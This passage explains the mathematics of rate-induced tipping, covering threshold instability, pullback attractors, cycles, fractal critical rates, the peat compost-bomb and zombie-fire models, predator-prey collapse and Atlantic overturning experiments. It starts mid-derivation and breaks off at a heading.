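$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -u + 2u^3 - y\,(u^2 - u^4 - y^2) .$$

For fixed $\lambda$ it has stable states at $u = \pm 1/\sqrt2 \approx \pm 0.71$ and an unstable resting point, a saddle, at $u = 0$, all with $y = 0$. The quantity $H = y^2 - u^2 + u^4$ determines the basins. While $\lambda$ is fixed, it obeys $dH/dt = 2y^2H$, so its sign never changes. If $H$ is negative, it falls until the system reaches one of the stable states, whereas a positive $H$ grows and the system diverges to infinity. The region with negative $H$ is shaped like a figure of eight lying on its side. Each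 lobe is the basin of one stable state, and the two lobes meet at the saddle.

When $\lambda$ rises smoothly from 0 to 0.65, the whole phase portrait shifts to the right by less than 0.71, the distance between the saddle and the right-hand stable state. Every earlier position of that stable state therefore lies in the basin of its current position, which would guarantee tracking in a system with one variable. In Kiers and Jones's simulations, the system tracked the stable state at a rate parameter of 1 but diverged to infinity at 5.

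By the end of the shift, the stable state's original position is only about 0.06 to the right of the saddle, where the lobe narrows to a point. A system that had not moved would still be just inside the lobe. But the forces that would return the system to the stable state act first on $y$, and at $r = 5$ the shift lasts long enough for them to push the system out through the side of the lobe.

An instantaneous shift would leave the system at its old position, inside the basin, and it would return to the stable state. Since the system tips at $r = 5$, it must track again at some higher rate, so there are at least two critical rates. For any path of this kind, sufficiently slow and sufficiently fast shifts are both safe and any tipping happens at rates in between, except in borderline cases where the old position ends up exactly on the edge of the basin. Testing such a system with only one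 very slow change and one sudden jump would therefore miss the tipping.

The one-variable argument relies on the motion at the end of the stretch covered by the stable state pointing back into that stretch. This can fail with two variables because, as Kiers and Jones explain, a state can lie in the basin while its velocity points in another direction.

Their replacement condition, *forward inflowing stability*, requires a closed, bounded region around the stable state at each stage of the shift, with the frozen system always moving inwards on the region's boundary. Each region must contain all the earlier ones, and the final basin must contain them all with some margin. A system that starts inside can then never leave, because the motion at the boundary points inwards and the boundary never moves inwards. It therefore tracks at every rate. Such regions are hard to find, and Kiers and Jones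 concede that the condition is hard to verify in concrete examples.

It becomes easy in *monotone* systems, where an increase in one variable never reduces the rate of change of another. Their example is

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -x_1^3 + ax_1^2 + bx_1 - a(b+1) + x_2, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = x_1 - x_2 ,$$

whose three resting points lie on the diagonal $x_1 = x_2$, at $-\sqrt{b+1}$, $a$ and $\sqrt{b+1}$. The middle one is a saddle. If $a$ rises from 0 to 2 while $b$ rises from 0 to 8 in step with it, the upper stable state moves from 1 to 3 and the saddle from 0 to 2. The saddle passes the upper state's old position, so a fast enough shift tips a system that starts there. The lower stable state moves from $-1$ to $-3$, away from the saddle, and a system that starts there tracks at any speed. For this family of systems, comparing positions settles everything except exact ties.

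### A critical rate as a connecting trajectory

For systems without such special structure, Wieczorek and colleagues developed a way to find critical rates directly. The first step is to choose which solution to follow. Many inputs change gradually from their initial level with no definite starting moment, so there is no natural time at which to place the system on its stable state. The natural choice is the solution that has been on the stable state since the distant past, called the *pullback attractor*. The name comes from imagining that you start the system from many nearby states at earlier and earlier times. The earlier the start, the closer together the resulting solutions are today, and in the limit they coincide. If the stable state in the distant past is a resting point with a definite rate of return, exactly one such solution exists.

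A threshold has one dimension fewer than the space of states, so it is a curve in a plane and a surface in three dimensions. States slightly to either side move away from it, while states exactly on it stay on it and settle at an edge state. The threshold is like a mountain ridge between two valleys. A ball that stayed on the crest would slide along it to a pass, which corresponds to the edge state. In the two-variable example above, the edge of the lobe is the threshold and the saddle is the edge state. With one variable, the threshold and the edge state are the same point.

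Threshold instability compares the stable state at one input level with the threshold at another, and it can now be defined in any number of dimensions. Wieczorek and colleagues measure the distance between the two, counted as positive on one side of the threshold and negative on the other. The stable state is *threshold unstable* if this signed distance changes sign for some pair of levels on the path. It is *forward threshold unstable* if this happens for a pair in which the stable state's position comes from an earlier time than the threshold's. In the two-variable example, no later threshold crosses an earlier position of the stable state as $\lambda$ rises. But if $\lambda$ falls from 0.65 back to 0, a later threshold does cross an earlier position, and a fast enough fall sends the system to infinity.

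Threshold instability guarantees tipping only for some input along the path, whereas forward threshold instability guarantees it for a given input after suitable retiming. Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The two-variable example tips at $r = 5$ as $\lambda$ rises, even though it has no forward threshold instability. The advantage of these conditions is that you can check them by freezing the input at various levels and comparing positions across those levels.

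A condition that is both necessary and sufficient requires the full system with its changing input. The trouble is that such a system generally has no resting points to work with. Wieczorek and colleagues restore them by treating the progress of the input as an extra variable, $s$, which runs from $-1$ in the infinite past to $1$ in the infinite future:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x, \Lambda(s)), \qquad \frac{ds}{dt} = \frac{r\alpha}{2}(1 - s^2) .$$

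The constant $\alpha$ sets how time maps onto $s$. The extended system includes the end points $s = -1$ and $s = 1$, where $s$ no longer changes and the equations describe the system with the input frozen at its initial and final levels, respectively. The resting points of these two limiting systems are also resting points of the extended system. The equations stay smooth at the end points if the input approaches its limits exponentially and $\alpha$ is not too large. Other choices of $s$ work for inputs that approach their limits more slowly.

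The old stable state is now at $s = -1$. It attracts nearby states in every direction except increasing $s$, so exactly one trajectory, the pullback attractor, leaves it and enters the region where the input changes. The final edge state is at $s = 1$, and the trajectories that end there form a surface with one dimension fewer than the extended space. Both the pullback attractor and this surface depend on $r$. At a critical rate, the pullback attractor lies in the surface and connects the old stable state to the edge state.

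The straight line that gave the exact formula for the one-variable model was a connecting trajectory of this kind, with $\lambda$ as the extra variable.

Wieczorek and colleagues prove that, when the edge state is a resting point, $r_c$ is the critical rate of typical ("non-degenerate") tipping if and only if this connection meets two further requirements. Trajectories at slightly lower and slightly higher rates must pass on different sides of the surface, and both ways off the edge state must lead to attractors. The tipping is irreversible if those attractors are different and reversible if they are the same. The one-variable model is a "degenerate" case because one of the ways off its edge state leads to infinity.

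You simulate the system at a trial value of $r$, see which side of the edge state it leaves on, and adjust $r$ until you are close to the value at which the connection occurs. Standard software can then follow this critical rate as other parameters change. This takes more work than comparing frozen positions, but it finds tipping that the comparison misses.

### Attractors that are cycles

Many stable states are not resting points. A system may settle into a regular oscillation, for example, and then the outcome of a shift can depend on the phase of the oscillation when the shift arrives. Alkhayuon and Ashwin (2018), in *Rate-induced tipping from periodic attractors*, studied this with a point that circles around a centre in a plane, at 3 radians per unit of time. With the centre fixed, the point's distance $R$ from it obeys

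$$\frac{dR}{dt} = aR - R^3 + R^5 .$$

For $a = 0.1$, a circle of radius 0.34 is stable. A second circle, of radius 0.94, is unstable, and points outside it escape to infinity, so it acts as the threshold. The centre then moves a distance of 8 along a straight line, following the same smooth course as in the one-variable model, $d\lambda/dt = r\lambda(8 - \lambda)$.

At $r = 0.1$, all trajectories track the moving cycle. At $r = 0.1344$, some track it while others escape, depending on their phase, and Alkhayuon and Ashwin call this *partial tipping*. It begins at a rate of about 0.133. At $r = 0.2$, all trajectories escape, which is *total tipping*.

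The intermediate range exists because a cycle has a ring of pullback solutions, one for each phase. In the extended space, which includes the position of the centre as an additional coordinate, these solutions form a tube, and the trajectories that end on the final unstable cycle form another. The two tubes can intersect over a range of rates, whereas a single trajectory lies in a surface only at special rates. Partial tipping starts and ends at rates where the tubes just touch.

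The example can have a third critical rate, at which one phase ends exactly on the unstable centre of the final cycle. For $a = 0.1$ this happens at about 0.198, within the range of partial tipping. For $a$ below about 0.016, it happens at a rate where all the other phases track, and the system also tracks at slightly lower and higher rates. Alkhayuon and Ashwin call this *invisible tipping*. An experiment would almost certainly miss it, since both the rate and the phase would have to be exactly right.

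Partial tipping matters more for testing, because a single run that tracks does not show that its rate is safe. A run that started at another phase might have escaped. Alkhayuon and Ashwin point out that a single escape does not show whether the tipping is partial or total either. To find out, you would have to repeat the same shift from many phases. If you don't know the phase in advance, you can only give a probability of tipping. Alkhayuon and Ashwin also prove that if the attractors along the path are uniformly stable, the system tracks them at all sufficiently low rates, whether they are resting points, cycles or something more complicated.

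### Fractal sets of critical rates

Even a system that starts from a single resting point can have infinitely many critical rates. Wang, Zheng and Altmann (2026), in *Fractals in rate-induced tipping*, found this in simulations of three small systems. One is a damped pendulum driven by a periodic force:

$$\ddot\theta + 0.1\,\dot\theta + \sin\theta = \lambda\cos t .$$

The stable state is an oscillation in step with the force. Sampled once per period, it is a single point, so its phase doesn't matter here. Wang and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1.195 at a constant speed and then held it there. The pendulum tracked the oscillation at every speed below about 0.04 and tipped at every speed above about 13. Between these speeds, which differ by a factor of more than 300, the outcome switched back and forth between tracking and tipping. Magnifying part of this range revealed further switches,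 as in a *fractal*, a set with endlessly fine detail of this kind.

A second example is a one-variable system that moves in discrete steps. It tracks at rates below about 0.771 and tips at rates above about 1.073. Between these values, Wang and colleagues show two rates that differ by only $10^{-9}$, where the system tracks at one and tips at the other. The slow-change guarantee still holds in these systems, so they track at every rate below the lowest critical rate, but they can also track at some higher rates.

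They give three conditions that together should produce such a fractal:

- In the frozen system at the final input level, the attractor's basin has a fractal boundary, formed by the states that approach an unstable chaotic set.
- The original position of the attractor lies outside its final basin.
- A small change in the input produces a small change in the state after any given number of steps.

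The second condition ensures that there is at least one critical rate. Near that rate, the system lingers close to the chaotic set after the input has almost reached its final level. At a given moment, the states produced by a small interval of rates around the critical rate form a short curve. Chaotic motion stretches this curve exponentially until it crosses the fractal basin boundary in infinitely many places, each corresponding to a critical rate. Wang and colleagues conclude that the set of critical rates has the same *codimension* $\alpha$ as the boundary, where a set's codimension is the dimension of the surrounding space minus that of the set.

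This number determines how much knowing the rate more precisely would help you predict the outcome. If you know the rate to within $\varepsilon$, the share of rates whose outcome you can't predict is proportional to $\varepsilon^\alpha$. With a simple boundary, $\alpha$ is 1, so ten times the precision cuts that share to a tenth. In the third example, the Hénon map, the set of critical rates has a dimension of about 0.66, so $\alpha$ is about 0.34, and ten times the precision only cuts the share to a bit less than half.

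There is no proof yet, only simulations and a heuristic argument. The fractal disappeared when Wang and colleagues moved the Hénon map to a final level at which the basin has a smooth boundary. In the one-variable example, an input that rises steadily forever gives a single critical rate, but the fractal returns if the rise starts fast and then slows. Wang and colleagues expect the effect in realistic models too, because other researchers have reported fractal edge states in climate models.

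### What should count as rate-induced tipping?

The end-point definition is simple to test, requires no choice of tolerance, and covers the Lorenz example, partial tipping and the fractal cases. But it applies only when the input settles down, so it excludes the steady drift in the one-variable model. It also misses reversible tipping, because the system ends at the same place whether the rate is above or below the critical rate.

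Wieczorek and colleagues also assume that the input settles, but they say the system undergoes rate-induced tipping if at some critical rate it ends at a state of the final system that is not an attractor, typically an edge state, while at another rate it does not. This includes reversible tipping, since a system that makes a large excursion at one rate and none at another may have to end at an edge state at some rate in between. A critical rate must also have no other critical rates arbitrarily close to it, so those in a fractal set generally don't qualify. Wang and colleagues instead call a rate critical if every interval around it, however small, contains both rates at which the system tracks and rates at which it tips.

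Some systems make a large excursion without involving an edge state. The size of the excursion grows very steeply as the rate increases. Close tracking is the only criterion here that detects this, and it also works for an input that never settles. However, the critical rate then depends on the tolerance, which somebody has to choose. Wieczorek and colleagues describe this kind of tipping but leave its theory to future work.

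*Rethinking the Definition of Rate-Induced Tipping* (2021) proposes instead that a system tips when its pullback attractor stops attracting nearby solutions. This definition needs neither a final level nor a tolerance. It includes reversible tipping through an edge state, because solutions that start on either side of the critical trajectory separate at the edge state. However, once a system has tipped into another basin and settled there, its pullback attractor attracts nearby solutions again, so the definition identifies the critical rate but does not by itself tell you whether a given faster rate leaves the system in the wrong state. It also misses a steep excursion without an edge state, after which all the nearby solutions come back together.

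The end-point, edge-state and loss-of-attraction definitions give the same critical rate when the input settles and a simple threshold separates two resting points. If the input keeps drifting or the system eventually returns, a reported critical rate means little unless the definition used is also stated.

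## Self-heating peat and collapsing prey: tipping in systems with fast and slow variables

Most of the systems described so far tipped to another stable state or to infinity. A system with a single attractor can still tip reversibly. This can happen when one variable reacts much faster than another, as soil temperature does compared with soil carbon, or prey populations compared with predator populations.

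### The compost bomb

Soil microbes give off heat as they decompose plant matter, and they work faster in warmer soil, which is why a large compost heap can catch fire on its own. Catherine Luke and Peter Cox at the University of Exeter found similar runaway heating in a simple model of peat under a warming climate and named it the "compost-bomb instability". Soon afterwards, Wieczorek, Ashwin and colleagues explained why the instability depends on the rate of warming in *Excitability in ramped systems* (2010). They say peat soils hold 400 to 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, about as much as the atmosphere.

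The model follows the soil temperature $T$ and the carbon $C$ stored under each square metre:

$$m\frac{dT}{dt} = A\,C\,R(T) - h\,(T - T_a), \qquad \frac{dC}{dt} = P - C\,R(T), \qquad R(T) = R_0e^{bT} .$$

Plant litter adds carbon at a constant rate $P$, and microbes release a fraction $R(T)$ of the store each year. That fraction grows 2.5-fold for every 10 °C of warming. Each kilogram released gives off heat $A$, and the soil loses heat to the air at a rate of $h$ times the temperature difference between them. The soil's heat capacity is $m$. The external input is the air temperature $T_a$, which rises at a constant rate $v$.

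With the air temperature fixed, there is exactly one resting point. There, the microbes release carbon as fast as the litter supplies it, so $C\,R(T) = P$, and the soil is warmer than the air by $AP/h$. With the paper's values, this difference is 8.15 °C at every air temperature. The carbon store is 50 kg per square metre when the air is at 0 °C, and about 9% smaller for each degree of warming. *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (2015) notes that this resting point is globally stable, so the soil returns to it from any starting state. The model therefore has no critical level of air temperature and no second state for the soil to settle into.

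The speed of warming matters because the soil temperature adjusts within about half a year, while the microbes take about 47 years to turn over the carbon. If the air warms slightly before the carbon store can change, the soil warms, the microbes release more heat, and the soil warms further. Near the stable state, each extra degree in the soil makes the microbes release about 75% of the extra heat needed to sustain it, so the soil warms almost four times as much as the air. If the air warms slowly, the microbes use up some of the carbon, and the soil warms only as much as the air.

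The amplification grows as the soil gets hotter relative to the air. Write $g = T - T_a$ for the temperature difference and $g_0 = AP/h$ for its normal value. If the soil always stays in heat balance, the two equations combine into

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{v - R(T)\,(g - g_0)}{1 - bg} .$$

In the numerator, warming air raises the soil temperature, and carbon loss from overheated soil lowers it. The denominator shrinks to zero at $g = 1/b$, which is 10.9 °C. If the numerator is still positive when the soil nears this limit, the temperature rises very rapidly. If the numerator has turned negative, the soil cools back towards its normal state.

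The dividing case is the speed at which the numerator vanishes exactly at the limit:

$$v = \frac{R_0}{b}\,(1 - bg_0)\,e^{\,bT_a + 1} .$$

For air at 0 °C this gives 0.075 °C per year. Wieczorek and colleagues derive the same expression as a first approximation to the critical rate. A fuller formula, which accounts for the air warming before the soil reaches the limit, gives about 0.08 °C per year, or 8 °C per century. Both formulas assume that the soil temperature adjusts instantly. In simulations with the soil's actual heat capacity, the critical rate is close to 0.09 °C per year, and warming at about that rate could bring the soil to 100 °C in around 20 years.

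They ran the model from the stable state at 0 °C with three speeds of warming. At 0.075 °C per year, the soil tracked the moving stable state. At 0.09 °C per year it produced one burst of heat and carbon, and at 0.3 °C per year it produced two. After these bursts the soil tracked the stable state in both cases, even though the air kept warming at the same speed. According to the formula, the dangerous speed rises with the air temperature, so warming at 0.09 °C per year stops being dangerous once the air reaches about 2 °C, and warming at 0.3 °C per year once it reaches about 15 °C.

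The same dependence makes cold soils more vulnerable. They store more carbon, and that store adjusts more slowly, so the critical rate falls by a factor of 2.5 for every 10 °C colder the starting climate is. For air that starts at −10 °C, the fuller formula gives a critical rate of only about 0.03 °C per year.

### A threshold without a second attractor

Without a second attractor, the frozen system has no basin boundary that could serve as the threshold. The threshold comes from the difference in speed between the two variables. Hold the carbon and the air temperature fixed for a moment and ask at which soil temperatures heat gain and heat loss balance. The answer is

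$$C = \frac{h}{A}\,\frac{T - T_a}{R(T)} ,$$

a curve called the *critical manifold*. It rises with soil temperature until the soil is 10.9 °C warmer than the air, and falls after that. On the rising part, a small disturbance in soil temperature dies away within months or a few years. On the falling part, it grows. The top of the curve is the *fold*.

The fold marks the largest carbon store at which the soil can still shed its heat. With the air at 0 °C, this limit is 52 kg per square metre, only 4% more than the 50 kg that the soil normally holds. The normal store and the limit both shrink by about 9% per degree of warming, so the 4% margin remains if the climate changes slowly. Sudden warming lowers the limit at once, before the store has had time to shrink. A jump of a little over 0.4 °C is enough to tip the soil, according to a formula in *Rate-Induced Tipping to Metastable Zombie Fires*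 (O'Sullivan, Mulchrone and Wieczorek, 2022).

When the air warms steadily, its temperature becomes a third coordinate, so the curve becomes a sheet and the fold becomes a line along it. The soil moves along the stable part of the sheet. Near the fold line, the outcome depends on whether the limit or the store falls faster. While the air is cold, the limit falls faster, and soil that reaches the fold line crosses it. Once the air is warm enough, the store falls faster and the soil turns back. The two fall at the same speed at a single point on the line, called the *folded saddle*.

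Exactly one trajectory runs along the stable part of the sheet, crosses the fold at the folded saddle, and continues for a while along the unstable part. Mathematicians call such trajectories *canards*. Soil that starts on one side of the canard reaches the fold and bursts, and soil that starts on the other side tracks. Faster warming moves the folded saddle towards higher air temperatures, and the canard moves with it. The critical rate is the speed of warming at which the canard passes through the soil's starting state. The canard separates tipping from tracking, as trajectories into an edge state did in earlier examples, although the frozen system here has no edge state.

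Wieczorek and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of systems with a folded sheet of this kind, a critical rate exists if and only if a folded saddle exists. They call such systems *excitable*, a term from the study of nerve cells. An excitable system has a resting state, responds strongly once a threshold is crossed, and then returns to rest. Most earlier work triggered the response with a sudden disturbance, but in the peat model a slow and steady change is enough.

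The threshold is perfectly sharp only if the soil temperature adjusts infinitely fast. Otherwise, a narrow bundle of canards follows the unstable part of the sheet for different lengths of time, and the response grows continuously but extremely steeply with the rate. O'Sullivan and colleagues show two runs of their version of the model at the same fixed air temperature. Both start with about 54 kg of carbon per square metre, and their starting values differ by about $10^{-18}$ kg per square metre. One returns directly to the stable state, while the other becomes very hot first.

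They call the bundle a *quasithreshold*. It leads to a *critical range* of rates instead of a single critical rate. The range is often too narrow to matter, but for a smooth warming of 3.5 °C, it stays about 4% wide even in the limit where soil temperature adjusts infinitely fast.

### Tipping that undoes itself

The compost bomb is a clear case of reversible tipping. Once the microbes have used up the carbon, they stop producing heat, the soil cools, and litter slowly rebuilds the soil's carbon. The burst involves no edge state, so it meets only one of the definitions of tipping compared earlier, the one based on close tracking.

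O'Sullivan and colleagues distinguish tracking from tipping by the path the soil takes to its final stable state. The soil tracks if it goes there directly, and it tips if it visits a hot state on the way. Rates at which it does neither make up the critical range. This definition needs a recognisable hot state, which the original model lacks. In that model, the temperature rises sharply until the carbon is gone. Fifty kilograms of carbon contain enough heat to warm the soil under one square metre by about 780 °C, but the microbes that release the heat would die before the soil got that hot.

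The original model can therefore describe the trigger but not the burst. Live Science's *Global Warming Could Fuel 'Compost Bombs'* reported when the model appeared that the researchers considered its numbers rough estimates. They acknowledged that the model left out microbes dying or going dormant at high temperatures, and they hoped to check it against a much fuller model of the land surface.

### Zombie fires

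Some peatland fires disappear from the surface in autumn, smoulder underground through the winter and flare up again in spring. O'Sullivan and colleagues propose that a main cause of these "zombie fires" is rate-induced tipping below the surface, whereas the usual explanation is that a surface wildfire has burnt its way down.

They change how microbial activity depends on temperature. It still grows with temperature, but only up to a die-off temperature, which they usually set at 70 °C, and it drops quickly above that. The critical manifold then bends back a second time and gains another stable part near the die-off temperature. Soil that goes over the fold lands there and stays hot until the carbon runs low. This hot state is *metastable*, meaning it lasts a long time but not forever, so the frozen system still has only one attractor.

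In one simulation, the soil starts with 120 kg of carbon per square metre, or about 3.6 metres of peat, and the air temperature follows a seasonal cycle based on records from Cherskii in northern Siberia. A heatwave in the tenth summer sends the soil into the hot state for more than a decade, and most of the carbon escapes. The soil then stays cooler than before for over a century while the carbon builds up again.

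The carbon store hardly changes during a heatwave, so the outcome depends on whether the soil gets too hot to cool again once the air cools, not on how fast the store changes relative to its limit. In the mathematics, an unstable heat balance at the current level of carbon replaces the folded saddle.

In another simulation, the mean air temperature rises by 4 °C over 200 years, with no heatwave. The soil tips after the first 1.1 °C of warming. The average warming rate is 0.02 °C per year, a quarter of the critical rate in the original example. But the air starts at about −10 °C, where the formula for steady warming gives a critical rate of about 0.03 °C per year. The warming also starts and ends gradually, so it is faster than average in the middle.

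The simple model can also reproduce the behaviour of Khvorostyanov and colleagues' more detailed model of a 12-metre column of Siberian permafrost. In both, the soil thaws, jumps to the hot state, stays there for about half a century and then cools suddenly. For this comparison, O'Sullivan and colleagues lowered the die-off temperature from 70 to 30 °C and switched off microbial activity below freezing. The match is evidence only that two equations can capture what the larger model does, not that real peat behaves this way. The simple model also doesn't include combustion. Microbes supply all the heat in its hot soil, so the step from hot soil to a smouldering fire is an additional assumption.

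### Too many predators for a shrinking habitat

A very similar threshold appears in a standard model of predators and prey. In Vanselow, Wieczorek and Feudel (2019), in *When very slow is too fast*, the prey density $u$ and the predator density $v$ obey

$$\kappa\frac{du}{dt} = u(1 - \phi u) - \frac{uv}{1 + \eta u}, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{uv}{1 + \eta u} - v, \qquad \frac{d\phi}{dt} = r .$$

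The unit of time is the average lifetime of a predator. The small number $\kappa = 0.01$ makes the prey react much faster than the predators, and $\eta = 0.8$ measures how long a predator takes to handle its prey. The external input $\phi$ is inversely proportional to the habitat's carrying capacity. It rises from 0.1 to almost 0.2, so the habitat loses about half its capacity.

For every fixed $\phi$ in this range, the two species have a stable state of coexistence at $u = 5$ and $v = 5 - 25\phi$. As the habitat shrinks, the stable number of predators falls from 2.5 almost to zero, while the stable number of prey stays the same. The populations track this state at $r = 0.005$, but at $r = 0.006$ the prey collapse even though their stable number has not changed.

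The folded curve now gives the largest number of predators that the prey can withstand. At $\phi = 0.1$ this limit is 2.53, about 1% above the 2.5 predators present in the stable state, and it falls as the habitat shrinks. The prey decline quickly as resources are lost, but the predators die off slowly. If the predators still exceed the limit when the prey reach the fold, they eat the prey faster than the prey can reproduce. As in the peat model, a canard through a folded saddle separates trajectories that collapse from those that track the stable state.

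The starting populations matter as well. At $r = 0.006$, Vanselow and colleagues also started the model with 7 units of prey and about 2 of predators, instead of 5 and 2.5. This time the populations tracked the stable state.

In the model, the collapse is temporary. The prey density falls to around $10^{-12}$ and stays very low while the predators starve. Once few enough predators remain, the prey multiply again and both species return to coexistence. A real population would be unlikely to recover this way, because a fall from 5 to $10^{-12}$ leaves about one individual in five trillion. Vanselow and colleagues therefore expect that a small random disturbance during the collapse could wipe out the prey, and then the predators.

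### A minimal model of extinction

Extinction can also be part of the equations, without any help from noise. Hennessy, Popović and Sattar (2026), in *A minimal model for rate-induced tipping to extinction*, object that the recovery in the 2019 model is an artefact. In that model, the state without prey or predators is unstable, so any trace of both populations will eventually grow back. They add the Allee effect, under which sparse prey die out, and simplify the way predators feed:

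$$\kappa\frac{du}{dt} = u(1 - \phi u)(u - a) - uv, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = v(u - 1), \qquad \frac{d\phi}{dt} = r .$$

Prey below the density $a$ now decline even without predators. This makes extinction a second attractor, alongside coexistence at $u = 1$ and $v = (1-\phi)(1-a)$. With $a = 0.5$, coexistence is stable for $\phi$ between 2/3 and 1. Hennessy and colleagues start at the coexistence state with $\phi$ at about 0.717, which is $\delta = 0.05$ above the lower end of that range, and raise it to 0.95. At $r = 0.01$ both populations track the moving coexistence state. At $r = 0.03$ both go extinct. The tipping is now irreversible, although a canard still marks the threshold.

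The equations are simple enough for an approximate formula for the critical rate:

$$r_c \approx \frac{(1-a)(2-a)}{2}\,\delta .$$

For these values it gives about 0.019. A second-order correction, which fits the simulations better, raises this to about 0.021.

In the formula, $\delta$ is the initial distance between $\phi$ and its critical level of 2/3. Coexistence becomes unstable if $\phi$ falls to that level. The closer $\phi$ starts to the critical level, the slower the rise that tips the system. Yet as $\phi$ rises, it moves away from the critical level throughout, as the input did in the fast reversals described earlier. The 2019 model behaves in the same way, with its critical level at $\phi \approx 0.089$.

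### Why a slow change can be too fast

The habitat loss that causes the collapse in the 2019 model is much slower than the population dynamics. Vanselow and colleagues illustrate this with typical values for plankton. At $r = 0.006$, the input $\phi$ changes by 0.000105 per day, while the algae can grow at a rate of 1.75 per day and the animals that eat them die at a rate of 0.0175 per day. The whole change takes about 950 days, around 19 times the roughly 50 days that the populations need to recover from a small disturbance near the starting state.

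The speed that matters is again that of the stable state, which depends on how sensitive the state is to the input. If $e(\phi)$ is its position,

$$\left|\frac{de}{dt}\right| = \left|\frac{de}{d\phi}\right|\,\frac{d\phi}{dt} = \frac{r}{(1-\eta)^2} .$$

With a handling time of $\eta = 0.8$, the stable state moves 25 times as fast as the input, or 0.0026 per day. With $\eta = 0.9$, it would move 100 times as fast as the input.

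A rate of 0.0026 per day is enough to cause tipping, even though it is small compared with the predators' death rate, because the estimated lag is larger than the distance to the fold. In units of a predator's lifetime, the stable state moves at a speed of 0.15, and the recovery rate near the start is about 1.1. The lag formula $v/k$ from the simplest case then gives a lag of about 0.13. The stable number of predators is only 0.03 below the fold at the start, and still only 0.10 below it when $\phi$ has reached 0.11. Using the speed of the input in the formula, instead of the speed of the stable state, would give a lag of about 0.005, which is too small to reach the fold.

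In the minimal model, the stable state moves only half as fast as the input, so high sensitivity can't explain the tipping. But the stable state starts just 0.002 below the fold, and at $r = 0.03$ the lag formula gives a lag of about 0.008. The populations go extinct during a change that lasts about 15 times their initial recovery time. A slow input is therefore dangerous if the stable state is very sensitive to it, the threshold is very close, or both.

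Peat is sensitive in this sense too. Warming of only 0.08 °C per year lowers the stable carbon store by about 0.37 kg per square metre per year. For the actual store to keep up with that decline, microbes have to release all the carbon in the new litter and over a third as much again from the existing store.

### What has been observed

All the critical rates in this section come from models. Wieczorek and colleagues cite the fires in Russia in the summer of 2010 as evidence that peat can become unstable in warm, dry conditions. When the University of Exeter issued its press statement on the two compost-bomb papers, *The 'compost bomb' could be linked to peatland forest fires*, the team was still exploring whether those fires were connected to the mechanism. Such fires alone can't show whether the rate of warming was responsible, since a hot summer brings high temperatures, drought and rapid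 warming together. Years later, Mulchrone, O'Sullivan and Wieczorek (2023) still described the instability as "theorized" in *Rate-Induced Tipping of the Compost Bomb*.

It is also uncertain whether real peat would tip only because of the rate of warming. Clarke, Ritchie and Cox (2020), in *Conditions for the Compost Bomb Instability*, note that models of the compost bomb have also shown bifurcation-induced tipping. Even the original equations have a critical level if you vary the litter supply, which is 1.055 kg of carbon per square metre per year in the standard case, instead of the air temperature. Above about 1.4 kg, the resting point lies beyond the fold and is no longer stable.

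Vanselow and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet reported a rate-induced transition in a natural ecosystem. They suspect that some known collapses may have been rate-induced, because researchers have mostly looked for critical levels and rarely considered the speed of change. They also point out that real populations can respond in ways the model leaves out, such as moving elsewhere or evolving. Feudel, Vanselow and Halekotte (2021), in *Evolutionary rescue can prevent rate-induced tipping in predator-prey systems*, added evolution to a model of this type and found that it could prevent the collapse, but only if the population started with a lot of genetic variation.

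## The Atlantic overturning circulation under slow and fast warming

The peat and predator-prey models have two variables each, so their stable states and thresholds can be worked out on paper. Nobody can do this for a full climate model, which calculates temperature, salinity, wind and currents at a great many points. Climate scientists have still looked for rate-induced tipping in such models, particularly in the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC).

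The AMOC carries warm surface water north through the Atlantic and returns cold water south at depth. According to RealClimate (2025), a blog by climate scientists, it delivers a quadrillion watts of heat to the northern Atlantic. Keating, in *Is global warming tipping key Atlantic ocean currents towards ‘collapse’?*, writes that it keeps Europe warm and influences rainfall around the world. The AMOC also carries salt north, which makes surface water in the North Atlantic denser and helps it sink, and this sinking sustains the circulation. If the circulation weakens, less salt arrives, the surface water becomes fresher and lighter, less of it sinks, and the circulation weakens further. Because of this *salt-advection feedback*, many models have a second stable state with little or no overturning. Dijkstra (2026), in *Multi-Stability of the Present-Day Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*,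 reviews models, observations and theory and concludes that the real circulation also has more than one stable state.

### Early experiments

Andreas Schmittner and Thomas Stocker at the University of Bern first reported in 1997 that the speed of carbon dioxide growth can determine whether the circulation survives. Their 1999 paper, *The Stability of the Thermohaline Circulation in Global Warming Experiments*, describes the experiments in more detail. The model averages each ocean from east to west and leaves out the seasons, so it needs little enough computing time to simulate thousands of years. Carbon dioxide rises from 280 parts per million (ppm) by a fixed percentage each year until it reaches a chosen maximum, where it stays.

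| Final level (ppm) | Growth per year | Years of growth | Circulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 | 1% | 69 | recovers |
| 650 | 1% | 84 | recovers |
| 650 | 2% | 42 | shuts down |
| 750 | 0.5% | 197 | recovers |
| 750 | 1% | 99 | shuts down |

Whether carbon dioxide levels off at 650 or 750 ppm, the circulation continues under the slower rise but stops permanently under the faster one. The eventual warming depends almost entirely on the final level of carbon dioxide, so it can't explain the difference.

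Warming adds heat to the surface of the North Atlantic, and warmer air also carries more moisture there from the tropics. As long as water is sinking, the ocean mixes the extra heat and fresh water into its depths. If they arrive faster than the ocean can mix them down, they build up near the surface and stop the sinking, and then the mixing stops too. In this model, the sinking stops mainly because of the fresh water.

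Schmittner and Stocker give a "threshold" of 650 to 700 ppm for carbon dioxide growth of 1% a year. The strong circulation is still stable at 750 ppm, so this threshold isn't a critical level in the sense used here. The slow run settled into the strong circulation after carbon dioxide had stopped rising, which is direct evidence of a stable state in the frozen system. Such evidence is much harder to get from a larger model.

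Lohmann and Ditlevsen (2021), in *Risk of tipping the overturning circulation due to increasing rates of ice melt*, varied fresh water instead of carbon dioxide, adding it to a global ocean model at a rate that increased faster in some runs than in others. If the freshwater flow grew fast enough, the circulation collapsed even though the flow stayed below the level at which a very slow increase causes a collapse. But they found no well-defined critical rate. The model ocean fluctuates chaotically, so near the dividing line between collapse and no collapse, the outcome also depended on small differences in the starting state. This resembles the problem of the fractal sets of critical rates described earlier, and a single run near the dividing line shows only one of the possible outcomes.

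### Three speeds in a full climate model

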